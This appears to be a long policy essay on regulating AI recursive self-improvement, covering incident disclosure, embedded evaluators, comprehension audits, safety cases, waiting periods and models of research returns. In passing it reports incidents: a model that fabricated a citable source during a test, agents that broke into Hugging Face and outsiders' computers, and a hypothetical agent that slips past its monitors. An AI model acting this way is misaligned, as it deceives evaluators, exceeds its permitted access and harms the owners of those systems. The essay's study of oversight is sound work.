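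The 1987 Montreal Protocol is only a partial precedent for standards on recursive self-improvement (RSI). Governments were unsure how much harm CFCs did, but they could count the tonnes that factories made. With RSI, people are unsure of the harm and also have no agreed quantity to limit.

### Evidence that a standard could create

Standards can produce some of the evidence that people are waiting for. After thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects, Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964. Doctors use it to report suspected side effects without having to prove that a drug caused them. Regulators didn't need to know how dangerous each medicine was before they designed the scheme, and the reports helped them find out.

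Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell made the general case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argued that evidence is essential to good policy, but that governments systematically neglect certain risks when they demand too much of it before acting. Research tends to favour harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, and companies choose what to disclose. Fully autonomous RSI would be hard to measure and unprecedented, so it is the sort of risk that governments would neglect if they held to a strict demand for evidence.

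"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" argues that regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks of AI. It lists 15 ways to do this, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It also compares seven jurisdictions, including the United States, the European Union and China, and finds that all of them could do substantially more.

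The paper's historical comparison is less helpful to people who want strict limits on RSI. It compares the fossil fuel industry's calls for more evidence around 1985 with the tobacco industry's around 1965. But by those dates there was already a good deal of evidence against both industries, whereas the evidence on RSI is thin, even inside the laboratories. So the paper strongly supports disclosure rules, but it can't be used to decide where to set a limit.

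OpenAI's delays in reporting incidents show how much a disclosure standard could help. On 16 September, the company described six misalignment incidents it had not previously reported. In one, from October 2025, a model was taking a test of whether it could cite public data. It couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting site and later tried to cite that file as its source. The public learned of this about eleven months later. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

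OpenAI said the industry had no standard for which incidents developers should disclose or what those disclosures should include, and it offered its own new framework as a first step. Under that framework, OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide which reports need further investigation. The company planned to work with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria.

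With common criteria, researchers could start to study whether incidents become more frequent as AI systems do more of the research. They would have to compare companies carefully, because one that looks harder will find more incidents and could appear less safe than one that doesn't look. The results would also be better evidence about alignment than about how fast AI is improving itself. Measuring that speed would also require companies to report how much of their research they have automated.

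### The precautionary principle

Much of this argument resembles the precautionary principle in environmental policy. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental harm.

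This version is quite modest, since it doesn't require governments to ban anything or act on every fear. If they applied it to RSI, they could no longer reject a proposal for standards solely because nobody can measure RSI yet. They could still reject one because it would cost too much or wouldn't work.

Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would stop an activity until its proponents show that it is safe. The main objection, made by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that they forbid every option, including precaution itself, because regulation and delay create risks too. A regulator who keeps an unproven drug off the market may prevent side effects, but some patients may die without it.

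Pachocki's essay raises the same difficulty. The strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was "the need to build defensive systems", such as AI that protects computers from attack by other AI. If he is right, training the next model or refusing to train it could each cause serious harm, and the strong principle would forbid both. Kahn called Pachocki's reasoning about defensive systems circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI.

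The Rio version avoids the paralysis because it covers only cost-effective measures. But nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without estimating how much harm it would prevent, and people disagree mainly about that estimate.

### A break-even illustration

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that estimate. Let p be the chance of serious harm from RSI before better measures exist, and L the size of that harm. Let e be the share of the harm that an early standard would prevent, and c the cost of the standard, including any innovation that it discourages. Acting early pays if

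p × e × L > c

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% (p = 0.1), the harm would be 100 times as large as the cost of the standard (L = 100, c = 1), and the standard would prevent a fifth of it (e = 0.2). The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, twice the cost, so it is better to act. If the standard would prevent only a twentieth of the harm (e = 0.05), the expected benefit is 0.5, and it is better to wait. The break-even point is e = 0.1.

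So two people can agree on how likely and how bad the harm is and still disagree about whether to set a standard. Dean Ball's doubts about standards designed by officials amount to a low estimate of e. If such standards made safety practices worse, as he feared, e would be negative, and the standards would not be justified however great the danger. OpenAI and others who want standards now must believe e is reasonably large.

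If the chance of harm were only 1%, the standard in this example would have to prevent all of the harm to break even. People who doubt that RSI will happen soon can therefore reject early standards for that reason alone.

Nobody has measured e for any RSI standard, and it probably varies widely between them. Lehane supports requiring companies to tell the owners of any system their models have broken into. That rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but it might help victims limit the damage next time. A requirement for human review might stop a dangerous experiment, but only if the reviewers understood the experiment and had the authority to halt it.

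Standards also differ in cost. A standard that cost a tenth as much as the one in the example (c = 0.1) would need to prevent only 1% of the harm to be worth having. Keeping records and reporting incidents may well be cheap enough to pass that test, even if they prevent little harm. A limit on how fast a company may improve its models would cost far more, so its supporters need much better evidence that it would work.

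## The case for starting with rules that need no measure

Some people would start with rules that take little effort to follow, such as record-keeping and incident reporting. They would agree on definitions, then on what companies must disclose and how people must oversee automated research, and they would add numerical limits only when measurement is good enough to justify them.

Starting with rules that need no measure and adding limits later assumes that recursive self-improvement (RSI) will arrive gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to develop oversight for self-improving systems, expects compounding improvements and considers a single breakthrough unlikely. If a breakthrough happened anyway, the limits might come too late to matter, although the earlier rules would still help people notice it.

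### Definitions and disclosure

Sarma and colleagues looked for policies that would work well across a range of plausible paths for AI development. A reporting rule is a good candidate. If progress stalls, companies will have filed some unnecessary reports, and if it speeds up, governments will have a record of when that began. A cap on the speed of research, by contrast, would be worth having only if research did speed up.

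The RAND paper also offers a taxonomy of activities relevant to recursive self-improvement. People need something like this to compare what companies report. An AI agent that fixes a bug in training code is doing something quite different from one that decides which experiment to run next, and a company that reported both as "AI research" would reveal very little.

Laboratories don't systematically report how much computing power they give to experiments that AI directs. This figure is probably easier to check than most, because large computing clusters usually log which jobs they run. It is much harder to trace which improvements came from an AI system's ideas, since people and agents develop many ideas together.

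Some rules would be useful even if AI never sped up research. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence later AI systems. Limiting what agents may access and logging what they do would reduce that danger now.

In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) wanted Congress to make CAISI prioritize monitoring progress towards RSI. CAISI could hardly do so unless companies told it what their models were doing inside the company. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require reports on the risks of internal use. But Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *AI #179 Part 2*, on his blog thezvi, that the bill would leave CAISI out, permanently override state laws and give enforcement to a single Commerce Department official. If that official wasn't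 interested, nobody else could enforce it.

The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to develop guidance together. It says there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Its project aims to identify such thresholds and to plan how people should respond when a system starts to modify itself. The response plan can come first, because a company can decide whom its staff must call and who has the authority to stop an experiment while people still disagree about what should trigger the response. The approach assumes that companies will help write rules that may later constrain them.

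### Incident reports with common severity levels

Nuclear regulators have shared a severity scale since 1990, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. It rates some events by how much radiation escaped, but even when none escaped, it can rate an event by how badly the layers of protection failed. The severity levels that OpenAI asked for in September could also take failed safeguards into account when no harm results. An agent that got out of its test environment and past its monitors, and did no damage only by luck, would then rank above one that a filter blocked at once.

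Early ratings can be badly wrong even when people have good instruments. In 2011, Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to level 7 within about a month. An AI standard would need to let companies revise their first ratings without treating every revision as a sign of bad faith.

American states already have different reporting rules. California gives companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. California counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, so the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify under that heading.

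In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin saw some signs that mandatory incident reporting could win a supermajority in Congress. A regulator could check whether reports arrived on time by comparing them with a company's logs. It would be harder to find incidents that the company missed or chose not to report, which is one reason to put outsiders inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

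In September, Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reports that Anthropic planned to give the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops.

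Amodei also wanted the evaluators to be able to publish their main conclusions about risks, incidents and their own access without the company editing them, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators access too.

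In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz thought the companies had not fully kept these promises. He approved of their letting evaluators in, but thought they were holding back some access to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report fit that description. Such redactions can leave an evaluator free to write any conclusion but unable to publish the evidence for it.

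Evaluators are also in short supply. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* referred to METR's "monopoly on trust". If companies and the public both rely on one small non-profit, it may struggle to cover every laboratory, and a company that falls out with it will have few credible replacements. A law would need to specify who chooses the evaluators and who pays them.

### Comprehension audits

An evaluator might find that a company had approved every change to its models without anyone there understanding those changes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a way to test for this. They think the volume of AI-written work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work too difficult for experts to follow. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looked at raw code any more.

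The figures that companies publish do not show whether people understand the work. When Anthropic says that Claude "leads" a task, it means that Claude completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, and a person can approve work without understanding it.

In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already know. The meeting might last ninety minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. Staff may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the experts' questions.

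The auditors ask how the work fits together, why the team made its main decisions, how it can fail and what the results showed. At least one person has to give an adequate answer about each important aspect. Nobody has to explain exactly why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows.

If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal release, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. Staff could appeal, and the company should not discipline them for failing.

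The auditors need to check only a sample. If teams would fail a share f of all possible audits, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If teams would fail 25% of audits, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail only 5%, that chance drops to 58%, and auditors would need 90 audits to reach 99%. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore also let auditors choose suspicious cases, such as large changes that people hardly discussed.

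These audits could slow self-improvement without anyone measuring its speed. If a person has to understand each important change, research can't go much faster than people can learn what the changes involve, which is also why companies may resist the audits.

However, a team can understand a dangerous experiment, so understanding may not make research safe. There is also little evidence yet that the audits would work. Bodkin and colleagues found that people in leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and writing fewer review comments per line. This suggests that reviewers are overstretched, but it doesn't show that an oral examination would help.

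### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company begins with a main claim, such as that a model cannot escape from the computers where it is being trained. It then divides this into smaller claims, for example that the model has no route to the internet and that monitors would notice an attempt to find one, and gives evidence for each.

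Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator, who knows the installation best, must argue that it is safe, and the regulator decides whether to accept the argument.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. This requirement would apply much earlier than a rule about releases, which matters for RSI because a model can help with research before it is released. But a model changes as it trains. Evidence that it couldn't deceive its monitors in the first month may no longer hold by the third, so the company would have to renew the safety case at intervals.

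The proposal also assumes that companies can write convincing safety cases for advanced AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers have published a structure for arguing that controls would contain even a misaligned model, but that nobody has demonstrated such a case. Until someone does, an honest regulator might have to reject every case it receives, and the rule would then amount to a pause.

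### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out five principles for a US law and described what Anthropic had already done towards them. Amodei still regarded stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, and that it had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Smaller internal experiments continued, according to Teknofilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad*.

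Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, says that in its October share prospectus, Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month and described it as protection against theft. If so, the delay may have had less to do with RSI than the November essay suggests.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers will not use the model to make future models more capable, but they may use it for safety work once they consider it safe enough to use internally.

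Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the five principles for a law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
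3. Companies would give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit would prevent fully autonomous RSI.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, several times as long as Anthropic's own. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build a better one, there could be at most about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, far more than any laboratory produces now.

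A rule that requires a wait also becomes stricter as self-improvement gets stronger, without anyone having to work out how fast AI is improving itself. Suppose that researchers using the old model work at three-quarters of the speed they could reach with the new one. A 90-day wait then loses them 22.5 days of progress. If they work at only a quarter of the speed without the new model, the same wait loses them 67.5 days.

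Critics distrust the people who would enforce such a rule. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as objecting that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but never discussed how to align the officials with the power to stop it. Amodei did want a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

### Where the rules still need measurement

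All of these rules contain some measurement or judgement, although most don't need a measure of RSI itself.

| Rule | What an outsider can check fairly easily | What someone still has to measure or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Whether a report arrived on time | How severe the incident was |
| Embedded evaluators | What access they have, and whether staff follow written procedures | How well aligned a model is |
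| Comprehension audits | Whether the meeting took place without forbidden help | How well staff understood the work when they approved it |
| Safety cases | Whether the company submitted one before continuing | How likely serious harm is, and how much risk is acceptable |
| Waiting periods | How many days have passed | Whether a model is much more capable than the last, and what counts as capabilities research |
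| Industry-wide pacing | Very little | How fast capabilities are advancing |

Anyone can count the days in a waiting period, but someone has to decide which models must wait. Stanton quotes Amodei as applying the rule to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", without a measure of what is significant. A company could make ten small upgrades, none of which would trigger the wait. A law could instead cover every new model above a certain size, but it would then delay many harmless models and miss improvements that make small models more powerful.

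The exemption for safety work is also hard to apply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce better-rated ones, began largely as alignment research, but it also made chatbots much more useful. A regulator reviewing that work in advance might have struggled to decide whether it qualified for the exemption.

Imprecision does less harm in some rules than in others. If two companies rate the same incident at 3 and 4, researchers can still learn from both reports. But when auditors grade the same level of understanding differently, one laboratory has to stop and another doesn't. Comprehension audits would therefore need testing, well before a government made them compulsory, to check whether different auditors give the same grade.

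Industry-wide pacing does not really belong with the other rules, because it needs a measure of progress that does not yet exist. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* says that any speed limit on self-improvement requires "a speedometer nobody has built", but a waiting period can work without one.

### Compliance on paper

A company could satisfy most of these rules on paper while its research became more dangerous. This has happened with safety cases. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", because the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe and missed the danger that destroyed it.

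Something similar could easily happen in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and Bodkin and colleagues say the certificates cover model development. Yet models from both companies broke into outsiders' computers during tests. The certificates may still have been accurate, because the standard checks whether management processes exist, not whether they keep a particular model under control.

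Mowshowitz, on thezvi, doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He said Anthropic had written one framework to comply with California's law while keeping another as its real policy.

An accurate report can also have no effect. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway. Rodriguez was arguing for a slowdown, but the example shows the weakness of a rule that requires companies to test without requiring them to act on the results. Comprehension audits and Amodei's testing rule are stronger in this respect because failure can stop the work.

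Disclosure can provide evidence for later rules even if it doesn't stop anything itself, as the Yellow Card reports did for medicines. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR's estimate of the company's speed-up came out the following month. A legal duty to disclose would also cover laboratories that don't volunteer.

More data won't necessarily show where to set a limit, though. Bodkin and colleagues cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, one of whom warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of runaway progress. Even after years of reports showing exactly how much research AI was doing, people might be just as divided about how much was too much.

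The promise to add thresholds later may also not be kept. In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time its models reached one level of risk, it would have defined the next. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model at one such level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the next. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and that it did have general thresholds for the next level. Firstpost reported that in February 2026 the company also weakened its pledge to halt work on new models if they outpaced its safety measures.

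Karnofsky favours rough early rules. He suggests that critics should look at how often companies revise those rules, and whether they list the important open questions and eventually resolve them. Under a voluntary policy, the company decides whether to do any of this. A law could instead require the regulator, by a fixed date, either to set a threshold or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

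## The quantity that would have to be measured

A regulator that wanted to set a threshold for recursive self-improvement would have to measure how much each improvement speeds up the next one. The share of research that AI does would not be an adequate substitute, since a high share need not mean faster progress.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the difference with an imaginary laboratory where AI does all the research. It starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. After two papers, the laboratory has learned enough to run two AI researchers on the same computers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though people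 do none of the work. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

Full automation need not bring about the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that ideas may become harder to find, or a shortage of something else may hold research back.

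### A simple model of returns to research

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed set of computers can do. Let I be all the research on AI software that anyone has ever done. Suppose that

A = k × Iʳ

where k is a constant and r is the returns to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

To double A, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, at a rate proportional to A, the research also goes twice as fast each time. Each doubling then takes

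2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, this number is below 1 and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows down.

If the first doubling takes four months, the model gives these results:

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Eleventh doubling | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 13 months | 78 months | 24 years |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 3.7 years |
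| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 2.5 months | 1.3 months | 2.2 years |

Eleven doublings make the software 2,048 times as efficient. The top and bottom rows end up more than two decades apart, but their second doublings differ by less than two months. Current measurements are too imprecise to detect that difference. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

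The model makes several strong assumptions. It keeps r constant, which can't be right forever because at r = 1.2 efficiency would become infinite after about three years. It assumes that a better AI system is ready for work at once, although training one can take months. It also assumes that ten researchers achieve as much in one month as one does in ten months.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a more general formula, in which each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The parameter p accounts for effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel and for limited computing power. The simple model is the case p = 1. The paper's median assumptions imply p = 0.3, and the eleventh doubling then takes 2.8 months at r = 1.2 and 9.8 months at r = 0.7. Doublings still get faster when r is above 1 and slower when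 it is below 1, but the two cases are much harder to tell apart than in the simple model.

### The computing bottleneck

The simple model's most important assumption is that computing power does not limit research. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. If their number grows and the number of chips doesn't, each of them can run fewer experiments, so the extra researchers add little.

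Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would do 900 times as much thinking, but on their median assumptions its software would improve only about 15 times as fast if it had the same computers for experiments.

Even that figure holds only if extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments. Otherwise, the gain would be smaller. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

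Eth and Davidson suggest some ways around the bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But the most informative experiments may be nearly as large as the leading models, and would need more computing power as those models grow.

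Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. An automated laboratory with a fixed set of chips might therefore discover algorithms that it couldn't exploit. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they kept getting larger computers, in which case the laboratory could look for algorithms that suit its fixed set of chips.

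A METR experiment gives some direct evidence of diminishing returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour kept producing improvements for longer. The experiment covered only one task, and METR drew the agents' curve from a single run.

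### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast cumulative human research has grown. If efficiency doubled three times while cumulative research doubled twice, r was 1.5.

Epoch's estimate of r for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition, the closest of these to modern AI. After allowing for gains that the data missed, they guessed that r was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where computing power stops growing.

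Five months later, Davidson and Houlden arrived at a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also started from Epoch's 1.4, so the two papers, which share an author, are not independent evidence. They then made five adjustments:

- They doubled r to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning.
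- They lowered it to 3, because a fixed supply of computing power would limit experiments.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get larger computers that open up easy new discoveries.
- They lowered it to 1.2, because they expected software to become harder to improve by 2030.

The first adjustment alone could decide whether r is above 1. Small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and left the other steps alone, their final r would have been almost exactly 1. With 2.5, it would have been about 1.5.

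### What the range means for a threshold

In the simple model, if the first doubling takes four months, the eleventh takes almost 11,000 years at r = 0.4 and about 20 hours at r = 3.6. Nobody should take either figure literally, but a range this wide is of very little use to a regulator.

Suppose a law required a company to stop once r passed 1. A regulator that acted when r was more likely than not to be above 1 might have to act on Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate after full automation. It would then have about a 40% chance of stopping a company whose progress would have slowed anyway.

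A more cautious regulator might wait until the whole range was above 1. The low end of the range is a third of the median, so the median would first have to reach 3. At r = 3, all eleven doublings together take less than 11 months, and the last takes little more than a day, so the regulator would probably be too late.

A measurement standard could specify which adjustments to make, so that two laboratories with the same data would report the same r. This would stop a company from choosing adjustments that keep it below the limit. But the standard wouldn't show that the specified adjustments were correct.

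Progress can be dangerous even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month. Progress slows from the start, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. A rule based only on r would not cover this case, although a limit on the speed of progress might.

### Feedback through capabilities and money

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and describe several ways one improvement affects the next. Each discovery can make later discoveries easier or harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which can help find better algorithms. More capable AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data.

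The route through money already operates, but it is slower, so their calculation leaves it out. They concentrate on the route from algorithms to capabilities and back, and find that acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI capability > 1

Each of these is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The return to research plays the same role as r. In the simple model, research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency, so the other two elasticities multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

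Cunningham and colleagues quantify this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to a model's score, and assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. On these figures, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

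Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough", even using the fourfold figure, which they thought was very likely too high.

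The 15% threshold is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the return to research would have been about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would have been enough. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

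The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point has been rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

If acceleration did begin, it might not last or spread to everything AI does. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the total computing power needed can never fall by more than half. AI might also improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, but much more slowly at work that needs broad judgement.

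### Delay and rising difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the time it takes for an improvement to affect later research. His model resembles the one epidemiologists use for infections, in which an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other. He defines a reproduction number for AI improvements:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, a is how strongly more capable AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. Suppose a small step in capability could make research 30% more productive, two-thirds of that gain reaches the next model after testing and training, and the same step makes further progress 10% harder. The gain that gets through is 20%, so R is 20 ÷ 10 = 2, and improvements amplify one another. If only a quarter of the gain got through, R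 would be 0.75 and the effect would die away.

R can be above 1 while people still take part, provided they review and use the AI's work efficiently. A laboratory that automates everything can still have an R below 1 if most of the AI's work fails its tests.

In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing R, because the company also reaches the harder problems sooner. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification, and slow progress doesn't rule it out. If R is 1.1 and an improvement takes six months to affect later research, the extra gain from that improvement takes at least about 3.6 years to double, so it would look like ordinary progress at first.

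A waiting period such as the one Amodei proposed would slow the process down but wouldn't bring R below 1. If R is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the extra gain can double about every 10 months at the fastest. Adding 90 days raises that minimum to about 15 months. A rule under which human reviewers rejected more of the AI's work could bring R below 1 by lowering χ.

Rising difficulty can also end the process. As researchers use up the discoveries available to one general approach, σ rises and R falls below 1, until a breakthrough makes new discoveries possible. Progress might therefore come in bursts. A regulator who found R below 1 after one burst couldn't assume it would stay below 1.

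Burtsev also shows that measuring one company at a time can miss the danger. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, but each also gains 0.4 from the other's, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Together they have an R of 1.1. If the laboratories were in different countries, each government could correctly report that its own laboratory was below the threshold. This is one of the better reasons for an international measurement standard.

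Nobody has directly estimated a, χ or σ, so Burtsev's simulations only illustrate what could happen. In one of them, R stays below 1, and AI with broad competence still arrives 2.7 years earlier than it would without feedback.

### What could be known in advance

Companies could report some of the missing numbers now. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the computing power used to train models since 2024, and for the shares of research spending that go to staff, experiments and running AI systems. They found no data on how much is spent running AI systems for research. A company could also work out how long its improvements take to reach the next model, and how many of its AI systems' ideas survive testing.

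Measuring the computing bottleneck requires experiments. A laboratory could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a survey asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would cost very little, but the answers would be guesses.

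Other quantities will become clear only afterwards. Historical estimates of r come from years when people did the research and computing power was growing, and nobody can check whether r will stay the same until both conditions change. Nobody can observe how hard the next discoveries will be before someone makes them, either. Davidson and Houlden estimate that after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits, and they admit that their estimate involves a good deal of guesswork.

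Nobody can measure a new model's effect on research before the model exists, but a company could measure it early by letting a few randomly chosen teams use the model before everyone else does. Anthropic's 14-day wait could provide time to start such a trial, if the company made an exception for the teams taking part. Two weeks would probably be too short to show how much the model helps with long research projects, which may be where its effect matters most.

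## What is measured today, and how well

Nobody publishes r, Burtsev's R or any other direct measure of how much one improvement speeds up the next. Companies and evaluators publish figures that are easier to collect, such as how much code AI writes, how long a task it can finish and how much faster staff think they work with it. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the available evidence "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

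### Code and working hours

Even a simple count depends on what people include. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, while The Decoder reported over 90%, a figure that comes from counting a different body of code.

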